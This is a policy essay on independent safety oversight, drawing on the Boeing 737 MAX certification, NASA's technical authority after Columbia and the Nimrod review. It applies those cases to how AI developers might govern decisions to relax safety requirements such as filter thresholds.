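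About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 unit members at Boeing, or one for every 33. Twenty-four of the FAA employees were engineers, and only six of those were senior. The international panel counted two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

Under the IEC 61508 scale, a system whose failure could kill very many people needs an assessor from an independent organisation. Boeing's unit was part of Boeing, and some of its members may have been even closer to the work they assessed. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation asked the FAA to look into conflicts of interest among Boeing engineers who assessed compliance for the agency and also finalised design details. An engineer who did both for the same system would not meet even the lowest level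 of independence in IEC 61508.

### How Boeing came to approve MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both fatal flights this sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

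The FAA usually scrutinizes new functions more closely. In June 2013, Boeing employees recorded their concern that presenting MCAS as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. An entry in Boeing's tracking system mentioned the cost of changing manuals and training. The employees took the plan to a member of the ODA unit, who agreed to it.

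Boeing told the House Committee in September 2020 that it had not hidden MCAS and that its employees had repeatedly named the system to regulators and airlines and called it new. MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system, so describing it that way was not simply false. Boeing had also mentioned MCAS in a 2012 paper for the FAA that listed 201 significant differences from the previous model.

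But the FAA relied on manufacturers to say which changes needed attention. Gates reported that the Inspector General found the agency did not focus on MCAS because Boeing had not identified it as significant. In effect, Boeing had reclassified the system under a description that would attract less scrutiny.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager of the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the redesign. According to the House Committee, when Teal approved the design of MCAS he did not know that it depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The options gave him a conflict of interest, but his lack of knowledge may have mattered more, because a chief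 engineer with no financial stake would still have needed someone to explain how MCAS could fail.

A few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA group responsible for pilot training agreed, unaware that the system had just become more powerful. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected their flights, but they did not tell the other FAA offices. Boeing did not update its certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company about the redesign.

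The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020). According to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment recommended granting Boeing's request for this authority without knowing that MCAS had been made more powerful. The FAA was supposed to delegate only low-risk items, but its view of the risk depended on what Boeing had told it.

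### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Some unit members did notice problems. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with MCAS in flight, a unit member questioned whether pilots could counteract it if it activated repeatedly. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded there was "No real requirement violation". The FAA did not hear of either concern.

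Boeing also had evidence that its assumptions about pilots were too optimistic. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four unit members knew of the result, but no rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee found no evidence that any of them did.

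A separate failure analysis rated a failure of the angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but an acceptable risk because it would be extremely rare. The Columbian reported that this analysis never reached the FAA either.

The unit members worked closely enough on the aircraft to see problems that FAA engineers could not, which is one of the main arguments for using them. But when colleagues dismissed their concerns, they had no easy way to raise them with the FAA, even though they represented it. They could also tell themselves that they had done their job, which was to check compliance with the rules, because Boeing had found no violation. An assessor who is responsible only for checking compliance may not report a danger that the rules don't cover.

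### The exception for the crew-alerting system

For the crew-alerting system, Boeing instead openly asked the FAA to relax a requirement. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an old design must meet the current safety rules, but it can propose exceptions. It has to argue that the change does not affect the area in question, or that meeting the current rule would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. An FAA engineer then reviews the evidence.

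Since 1982, newly designed airliners have commonly had a system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 did not have one. In June 2012, a Boeing presentation warned that the 737's existing alerts would not meet the current rule, and that complying would be expensive, risk delays and require more pilot training. It proposed asking for an exception on the ground that compliance was impractical because the cost was out of proportion to the gain in safety. The presentation also suggested getting help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story" and getting "buy-in" from members of the ODA unit.

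The FAA noted in February 2014 that it might disagree with Boeing about the reasons for some exceptions, but it eventually granted this one. Boeing had also argued that the MAX's cockpit should stay similar to those of other 737s. This was reasonable, since a pilot may fly both and could be confused by differences. The similarity also helped Boeing sell the aircraft, because one of the programme's main goals was to spare existing 737 pilots extensive retraining.

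This decision had several features that relaxations by AI developers often lack, including written criteria, a formal request and a deciding authority outside the company. The FAA still depended on Boeing for the cost estimate and much of the safety argument. Boeing's plan to seek support from unit members before making the request is more troubling, because those members were supposed to represent the agency that would judge it.

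It is harder to tell whether the FAA gave the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, noted in September 2019 that several simultaneous alerts can make it harder for pilots to find the right procedure. Some experts believe that a modern alerting system would have reduced the confusion on both fatal flights. That is plausible, but it depends on how the pilots would have reacted to different displays.

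### The alert that did not work

Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, and an alert is supposed to warn the pilots when the readings disagree. The FAA-approved design included this alert, so every MAX had to have a working one. The alert did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this in 2017 but kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or the airlines. According to the House Committee, a member of the ODA unit also knew and did not tell the FAA.

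The FAA had not granted a waiver for the alert, but Boeing in effect gave itself one by delivering aircraft that did not match the approved design. An AI developer does something similar if it loosens its safety filter after testing.

Boeing did not class the alert as safety-critical, and a working alert might not have saved either flight. But it would have warned pilots that the sensors disagreed, and false sensor readings triggered MCAS in both crashes. In July 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, confirmed that Boeing had been required to deliver working alerts. The House Committee complained in September 2020 that the FAA had still not held Boeing accountable.

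### When FAA managers overruled their own specialists

In several cases FAA specialists knew about a risk and objected, but their own managers decided in Boeing's favour, so more candour from Boeing's unit members would not have solved every problem.

One dispute concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder. In 1989, fragments from a failed engine cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10 airliner, and 112 people died when it crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Federal rules require manufacturers to minimise the hazard from such fragments. The FAA warned Boeing in 1997 that it would review the design of the 737's flight controls if the aircraft got new engines. The MAX had new engines, but FAA managers proposed in 2016 to let Boeing show compliance without changing the design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree.

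Under the FAA's internal procedure for such disputes, a four-member oversight board convened a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' proposal did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and the board agreed. The manager with authority to decide closed the case, replying that the FAA had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. The FAA approved the MAX two months later. By the House Committee's count, at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had recommended otherwise.

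The House Committee accepts that FAA managers may overrule their specialists, but objects that the manager did not address the substance of their concerns. The specialists had asked whether the design was safe enough, and the manager replied that the agency had followed its procedures. The dispute shows that an assessor can do careful work and still have no influence on the decision. The crashes do not show who was right about the risk, because the cable played no part in either of them.

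Another dispute was about the Boeing 787, an airliner made largely of carbon-fibre composites. These materials conduct electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wings to stop lightning from igniting the fuel inside. It later decided the foil was unnecessary and left it off about 40 sets of wings before the FAA approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the new design. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

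Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with this sequence. He said manufacturers may build whatever they like at their own financial risk, as long as they do not deliver it without approval. An FAA official who had worked on the case suspected that Boeing had built the wings first so that it could tell the agency a refusal would waste millions of dollars' worth of them. Anthropic's board was in a similar position to the FAA's when it approved the narrower security standard just before the release of Claude Opus 4.

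The third case is the only one in which later events supported the specialist. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told Congress that a colleague had proposed putting the 787's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which approved the batteries without a container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container that vented outside the aircraft. The NTSB faulted both Boeing's safety assessment and the FAA's review of it.

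### Why the regulator leaned towards Boeing

The FAA is a separate organisation with its own managers and public funding, so it would easily satisfy the strictest level of independence in IEC 61508. Its managers earned no bonus when Boeing delivered an aircraft. The House Committee attributes their behaviour to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

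The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed FAA staff for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020. One employee said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". In the service that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents believed that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the aviation safety organisation, 43% did not believe that the FAA delegated certification work appropriately. Other answers were more positive, with 71% saying that their immediate manager supported safety.

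Only 1,814 of the 7,147 employees answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. It also took place after the crashes, when staff had good reason to be critical. The results are still useful evidence about where the pressure came from, because respondents trusted their immediate managers much more than the agency's senior leaders.

FAA officials faced pressure to be lenient, because manufacturers complained about delays directly to senior managers, while the risk of an accident was distant and uncertain. In other cases, fear of blame for accidents can make officials too strict. A public official's incentives can therefore favour leniency or strictness, depending on whose complaints reach the official first.

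Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots responded when MCAS failed. The staff also said that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review of the crashes. Party politics is unlikely to explain the criticism of the FAA, since the Senate investigation took place under a Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, and Democrats led the House inquiry, which also criticized the agency.

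### Surveys of undue pressure at Boeing

In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee. Leverkuhn and Teal both told the committee's staff that they had known about the survey, but neither considered undue pressure a significant problem.

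The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a safety finding. The true effect could be smaller than the 39% figure indicates if some respondents felt pressure but resisted it, or larger if others gave way without noticing, as research on auditors suggests may happen. The 29% figure is more directly concerning, because a company cannot learn about pressure from employees who are afraid to report it.

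Other evidence supports the survey. The Inspector General documented cases in which Boeing managers pressed unit members to give approvals "without sufficient time to perform a review", according to Gates. In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action against Boeing over undue pressure on unit members. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept its answer. The agency opened two more investigations into possible pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

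Before the MAX entered service, the FAA had tried to address a related problem through a settlement with Boeing that took effect in January 2016. The settlement covered a range of quality problems and barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. Even the full $36 million was a weak deterrent, because Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit between 2010 and 2015.

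### Did delegation cause the crashes?

Delegation probably made it harder for the FAA to find the flaws in MCAS, but the evidence does not show that the agency would have found them without delegation. The international panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have required a special review if they had fully understood MCAS. That review would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the controls pilots use to raise the nose. But an FAA engineer responsible for the approval could have made the same mistake as Boeing's unit after receiving the same outdated description.

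Boeing and the FAA also followed the established certification process when they approved a dangerous aircraft, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), its main report on the subject. The Inspector General criticised the process for giving too little guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft and for not ensuring that unit members were adequately independent.

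The evidence of undue pressure is also less direct than it appears. Insurance Journal reported that none of the problems the Inspector General found with Boeing's ODA unit related directly to work on the MAX. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) said more cautiously that these problems were not specific to the MAX but may have affected its certification.

FAA officials made several of the important decisions themselves, including granting the crew-alerting exception and agreeing to take MCAS out of the manual. After the first crash, the agency did not question Boeing in detail about MCAS until January 2019. Its staff then concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed in March. The FAA itself could have grounded the MAX during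 those months.

The crashes had other causes. Boeing's engineers relied on one sensor and expected pilots to react faster than they did. Before the Indonesian crash, a mechanic had installed a faulty sensor, and the crew of the previous flight had not fully reported how they regained control. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, this case has no comparison group, because the FAA never certified an identical aircraft without delegating the work.

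### The case for delegation

Aviation authorities around the world use delegation because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any outsider. The FAA would struggle to replace them. To match Boeing's 1,500 unit members one for one, the agency would need about 33 times as many people as it had in its Boeing office. It would probably have to recruit many of them from Boeing, and their knowledge would go out of date once they stopped working on new aircraft.

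The safety record also counts in favour of the system. The FAA finished introducing ODA in 2009, and from 2010 to 2018 American airlines had a single passenger death, while the country had more than ten million commercial flights a year. This record makes it hard to argue that delegation generally produces dangerous aircraft. It is weaker evidence about new designs, because many aircraft in service during those years had been approved before ODA existed.

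After the crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation appointed a Special Committee of outside experts, which opposed dismantling the delegation system. The Special Committee asked people from across the industry whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied to certify it as a new aircraft. They consistently said no, according to the Special Committee's findings as quoted by the House Committee. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have had to meet current rules on crew alerts. The question was about which rules applied to the MAX, so the answer does not settle who should have checked whether the plane met them.

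The international panel was more critical. It concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of the MAX's certification, but it too wanted to improve the existing system rather than replace it, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

The panel also warned that some FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been too little involved in the work. An agency that delegates nearly everything can lose the knowledge it needs to supervise the people it delegates to. The case for delegating to experts therefore depends on the regulator keeping enough of the difficult work to maintain its own expertise.

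### Repairs since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires the FAA to approve new members of a manufacturer's ODA unit, which restores some of the agency's control over who is selected, although manufacturers still pay the members. It also introduced civil penalties for supervisors who interfere with a unit member's work.

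The Act also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived in December 2022. Congress then exempted them, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to the MAX. Elected legislators had more authority than Boeing or the FAA to make that trade-off, and they made it in public, but they too were dealing with a manufacturer that had aircraft waiting for approval.

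In the February 2021 report, the Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. Gates reported that the agency expected some to take almost five years, partly because it wanted to coordinate with foreign regulators. The FAA also began setting up an office to protect unit members from undue pressure. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on changed aircraft and its provisions for exceptions.

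The 2020 Act also required an expert panel to examine how manufacturers use ODA. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), 44 of the panel's 53 recommendations were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all of them. In October 2024 the Inspector General was still reporting concerns about undue pressure.

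The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from June 2025. Since the crashes, it had kept for itself the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft. In 2022 it had also stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 787 because of production problems. The FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September it would let Boeing issue certificates for some of these aircraft again, in alternate weeks with the agency.

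This arrangement allowed a rough comparison. Over eight months, the findings on production quality were similar whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, according to the FAA (2026). On 20 July 2026, the FAA returned the task of issuing them to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It said its inspectors would continue to monitor production and could spend more time looking for problems earlier in the process.

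The comparison is encouraging, because both sets of aircraft came from the same factories in the same period. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching closely, and the agency's own staff made the comparison. The task is also much easier to check than the approval of MCAS was, because an inspector can compare a finished aircraft with its approved design, whereas someone approving a new design has to judge whether it is safe enough. Boeing's current authorisation runs until mid-2028, when the FAA will have to decide again how much of that judgement to delegate.

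## Has a separate authority over waivers worked?

NASA and the British Ministry of Defence have no outside regulator like the FAA to approve their spacecraft and military aircraft. After fatal accidents, each moved some authority over safety away from its project managers but kept it inside the organisation. Neither reform had a comparison group, so the evidence comes from accident inquiries, written rules and later reviews.

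### Why the Columbia board wanted to move waivers

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation as much as the foam.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam struck a booster rocket. Managers approved the next launch by repeating earlier assessments, reasoning that the head of the team managing Columbia's final mission later called "lousy". After Columbia launched, the engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the shuttle in orbit, but programme managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle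 was in danger without the images that could have settled the question.

The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, technical requirements and waivers, so the programme that had to meet launch dates also decided which requirements to waive. NASA's list of critical hazards included 4,222 that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and the agency had granted waivers for 3,233 (77%) of them. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Many may have been justified, since NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

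The programme also paid for most of its own safety checks by buying services from safety offices at NASA's field centres. One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at once, so he had to review his own work independently. During Columbia's flight, the safety staff said very little about the foam. The board attributed this to a lack of resources and technical capability independent of the programme.

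Earlier inquiries had found similar problems. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff still depended on its programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that most NASA safety managers thought central funding would make them independent, but NASA did not introduce it.

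The Columbia board made two main recommendations about independence. The first was to create an engineering authority outside the programme that would set technical standards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and be the only body that could grant waivers. Headquarters would fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The second was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, so that a separate organisation would check the programme's work.

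The US Navy already had a similar arrangement. Under SUBSAFE, its programme to prevent submarines from flooding, a programme manager cannot adjust a safety requirement without approval from both the technical authority and a separate organisation that verifies compliance. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme also separates technical authority from programme management, and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

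The board's only numerical comparison is harder to interpret. The Aerospace Corporation independently checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch, and 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and testing, so the independent checks may not explain the whole gap.

### What NASA set up

Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, called the engineering authority one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations. According to SpaceNews, he chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help set up and lead it. NASA gave "technical warrants" to individual experts, each responsible for a system such as the shuttle's orbiter or for an engineering discipline. A warrant holder could approve or refuse departures from technical standards. The experts did not report to programme managers,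 and headquarters paid for their work from a general pool. Their authority equalled a programme manager's only on questions of human safety.

This system lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who succeeded O'Keefe in 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering organisations at NASA's centres. NASA now has three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety, and health and medical.

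NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains how technical authorities handled waivers under the agency's 2007 rules. Engineers paid by a project could not hold technical authority, though its chief engineer, who was paid from elsewhere, could. If a technical authority refused to waive one of its requirements, the decision was binding. The project manager could accept it, appeal to a higher level or withdraw the request.

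Projects can still relax requirements they set for themselves. Suppose an AI developer requires all its filters to catch 99.9% of hazardous requests, and one product team sets itself a stricter target of 99.95%. Under NASA's approach, the team could return to 99.9% on its own but would need the technical authority's approval to go any lower.

Under *NPR 7120.5*, NASA's rules for managing space flight projects, technical authority comes from the administrator. Authority over engineering and safety passes through the associate administrator, NASA's third-ranking official, to the chief engineer and the safety chief, and then to the centre directors, who delegate it to selected staff. The programmes these staff oversee must not fund them. NASA's *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, a budget document, lists a separate fund that covers the headquarters engineering, safety and medical offices.

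The Columbia board had asked for more separation than this. Centre directors are responsible for the success of projects at their centres, although they do not normally decide a project's cost or schedule. A project manager must also agree to the appointment of the project's engineering authority. This may help the two work together, but it also lets the manager reject someone known for refusing waivers.

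### When a technical authority and a manager disagree

NASA requires its technical authorities to agree formally before a project accepts a remaining risk to safety or to the success of a mission. If an authority and a manager cannot agree on an important decision, each takes the dispute to the next level of management, and the final appeal goes to the administrator. *NPR 7120.5* lets the manager "proceed at risk" in the meantime if that seems best for the project, though the next level up must be told, so an objection doesn't automatically stop the work. A refused waiver should constrain the manager more, because the three responses NASA lists do not include going ahead anyway.

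One dispute reached NASA's top management in 2006, before the shuttle flight STS-121. Programme managers decided to launch, and NASA's engineering and safety officials appealed because they feared foam would come off another part of the fuel tank. In *The Role of Governance*, written while he was administrator, Griffin says the process worked well because such a big decision deserved top management's attention.

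The appeal brought the objection to the person in charge, which had not happened with the engineers' concerns about Columbia. But the administrator is responsible for schedule and cost as well as safety, so the final decision was not independent in the way the Columbia board had wanted. Griffin allowed the launch, and the crew returned safely. That does not prove the objectors wrong, because shuttles had survived foam strikes for 22 years before one was fatal.

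The shuttle's later record is also weak evidence. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights between the loss of Columbia and the programme's end in 2011. If the risk had stayed at two in 113, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and its inspections, so even a clear improvement could have had several causes.

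### Reviews from 2017 to 2026

In February 2017 NASA began an internal review of whether it was meeting the Columbia board's intent (NASA, *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive*, 2018). Senior managers decided to keep both the technical authority structure and its independent funding (NASA, *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo*, 2018). The decision shows that the arrangement still had support 15 years after the accident, but NASA was judging its own compliance.

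The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, is more independent. Congress requires it to report every year on NASA's compliance with the Columbia recommendations. In February 2026, NASA announced that the panel's latest report had named technical authority, workforce, budgets and the way the agency buys spacecraft among the connected causes of its biggest challenges. Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) adds that the panel stressed that NASA needs a strong and independent technical authority as it relies more on commercial companies.

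In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor. The Columbia board found that NASA's own engineering capability then declined, so the agency depended on the contractor to find and resolve problems. An authority that depends on a contractor in this way can still refuse a waiver, but it may not know enough to tell when it should.

The panel was also concerned about the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner. After thruster problems, NASA brought the spacecraft back empty, and its two astronauts stayed on the International Space Station for nine months. ISS Tracker's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans* reports that NASA did not classify the problem as a mishap or a "high-visibility close call". The panel said this left parts of the organisation confused about who had which authority. NASA's final decision was cautious, but the Columbia board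 had hoped to prevent this kind of confusion by letting the engineering authority decide what counted as an anomaly.

In May 2026 NASA announced that the directorates that run missions would report directly to the administrator (NASA, 2026). Centre directors would still report to the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who also became chief engineer. Isaacman (2026), in *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, argued that taking the missions out of Kshatriya's chain of command would let him advise more objectively, in line with the Columbia board's conclusions.

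That argument is somewhat persuasive, because the technical and programme chains of command now meet only at the administrator. However, a dedicated chief engineer can give technical questions more attention than someone who also manages NASA's centres. Under *NPR 7120.5*, the associate administrator also decides whether the largest projects may move to their next stage. If Kshatriya kept that role, he would both approve a project's progress and be its most senior engineering authority.

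Isaacman gave Kshatriya 60 days to recommend ways to strengthen the technical authorities without reducing their independence. He also asked the authorities to work with "rigorous impatience", which could mean faster decisions or more pressure to agree. In August, Kshatriya announced Nathan Vassberg's appointment as safety chief, according to NASA Watch's *Nathan Vassberg* (2026). Vassberg had been acting chief since December 2025, and an acting official generally has less job security when refusing a request.

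### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that fuel had touched a very hot part of the aircraft, in an area that had no fire protection and that the crew could not reach.

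The Ministry of Defence had a chance to find this danger before the accident. Since 2002, its regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case, to identify and deal with potentially catastrophic hazards. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew up the third. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the official review's view that this incident should have been a "wake up call".

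Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, published it in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in an extract reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers. Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems substantially responsible for the failure and QinetiQ partly responsible. He found that QinetiQ had indicated it was satisfied with BAE's work without properly checking it.

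QinetiQ belonged to neither BAE nor the ministry, so it was formally more separate from the project than NASA's technical authorities are from the projects they oversee. But its client was the Nimrod project team, which wanted a finished safety case and wrote part of it. QinetiQ therefore had the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by the company it checks. Nobody can tell how much this conflict influenced QinetiQ, since a careless adviser with independent funding could also have failed to check the reports.

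After the review, QinetiQ's board appointed a former High Court judge, Sir Robert Nelson, to examine the company's advisory work. According to the company statement *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*, he would report to the same board.

### The Military Aviation Authority

According to a ministry statement quoted by Aviation News, Haddon-Cave wanted regulation and audit to be more independent of the people who deliver aircraft for daily operations. The ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in his *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The most important was to create a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which began work in April 2010. It had about 250 staff, 60% of them military and the rest civilian, according to Atherton's *The UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA)* (2014).

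The MAA regulates the people who design, operate, manage and maintain military aircraft, much as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority regulates civil aviation. The Ministry of Defence's *MAA Charter* describes it as independent and autonomous but still part of the ministry. The defence secretary appoints its director general, a senior military aviator, who at first reported to one of the ministry's top civil servants. In 2015 the ministry merged the MAA into a new Defence Safety Authority, whose head is directly accountable to the defence secretary, according to the announcement *Formation of Defence Safety Authority (DSA)*.

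The ministry also had outsiders audit the new regulator against Haddon-Cave's recommendations. The MAA External Audit Panel found that people responsible for air safety understood the MAA's role and recognised its independence. This recognition is a necessary first step, but it doesn't show that the MAA finds dangers the previous system would have missed.

### Comparing the arrangements

| | Shuttle safety staff before 2003 | NASA's technical authorities | QinetiQ on the Nimrod | MAA in 2010 |
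|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Overlapping lines to the centre, the programme and headquarters | Centre management, with appeals up to the administrator | The project team, as its client | A senior civil servant |
| Funding | Mostly the Shuttle programme | Separate from the programmes | The project | The ministry |
| Competence | Too few staff, with little ability to run their own analyses | Senior specialists who sit on project boards | Technical specialists who did not properly check the work | Military and civilian aviation staff |
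| Power to stop | A headquarters signature on the certificate for each flight | Can refuse waivers, subject to appeal | None, because it only advised | Regulatory powers similar to the civil regulator's |

The formal power to stop a project is not enough by itself. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's headquarters safety office had to sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, but its staff could not independently test the programme's claims. QinetiQ presumably had the expertise to find errors in the safety case, but it had no power over the project and depended on it for the work.

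Being a separate organisation also helped less than one might expect. As an outside company, QinetiQ could have met even the strictest level of independence in IEC 61508. NASA's technical authorities belong to the same agency as the projects they oversee, but they have separate funding and can make binding decisions. Two cases can't establish which of these features matters most, but they suggest that an authority needs separate funding, its own expertise and the power to refuse, because a gap in any one can make the others ineffective.

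### Knowledge and responsibility

The main objection to a separate authority is that it takes decisions away from the people who know the project best. The Columbia board's findings partly support this objection, because safety staff in meetings about the shuttle nearly always had less information than programme staff.

The programme managers who made the decisions did not have the crucial knowledge either. Engineers at two NASA centres exchanged emails about how serious the foam strike might be, but the emails never reached the mission's managers. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor. Keeping a decision inside a project doesn't guarantee that the person making it has heard from the engineers who understand the problem.

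Separate authorities can also stay close to the work. The Navy's reactor programme regularly moves senior headquarters staff into field posts, records the reason for every technical requirement and keeps its director for at least eight years. NASA's technical authorities sit on the boards that approve changes to a project, so they hear about problems early and learn the background, but they risk coming to share the project's assumptions. The Columbia board warned of a similar risk with quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who worked within the division that prepared shuttles for flight.

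A manager might also take less care if somebody else has the last word on safety. NASA's rules keep the manager responsible for safety as well as for cost and schedule, whatever the technical authority decides. The Ministry of Defence named "duty holders" with legal responsibility for air safety. FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety* reported that this chain of responsibility runs down from the armed services, so it does not pass to the regulator. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the Nimrod review's principles for safety cases, which include making them "home-grown", so the people who run an aircraft should also help write its safety case.

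These rules settle who is accountable, but they can't make each party do its own checking. BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ all worked on the Nimrod's safety case, but its errors remained. An extra reviewer adds little safety if they rely on the previous reviewer's work.

An AI developer could adopt most of NASA's arrangement without waiting for a regulator. For the chatbot filter, a technical authority with its own budget would decide whether to relax requirement A, and would attend the product team's meetings about the filter. The product manager could appeal, as at NASA. But the final appeal would normally go to the chief executive, who, unlike NASA's administrator, has a financial conflict of interest, so the developer would need to send it to someone else.

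## Can an outside reviewer know enough and stay independent?

Someone outside an AI company has no stake in its next launch, but starts with little of the information needed to judge whether to relax a requirement. Before agreeing that requirement A could drop to 99.0%, a reviewer of the chatbot filter would want to know which hazardous requests got through, how the engineers chose the test set, and whether a better filter is a month or a year away. The company holds all of this information and can grant, limit or withdraw access to it, so a reviewer can come to depend on the company's goodwill even if someone else pays for the review.

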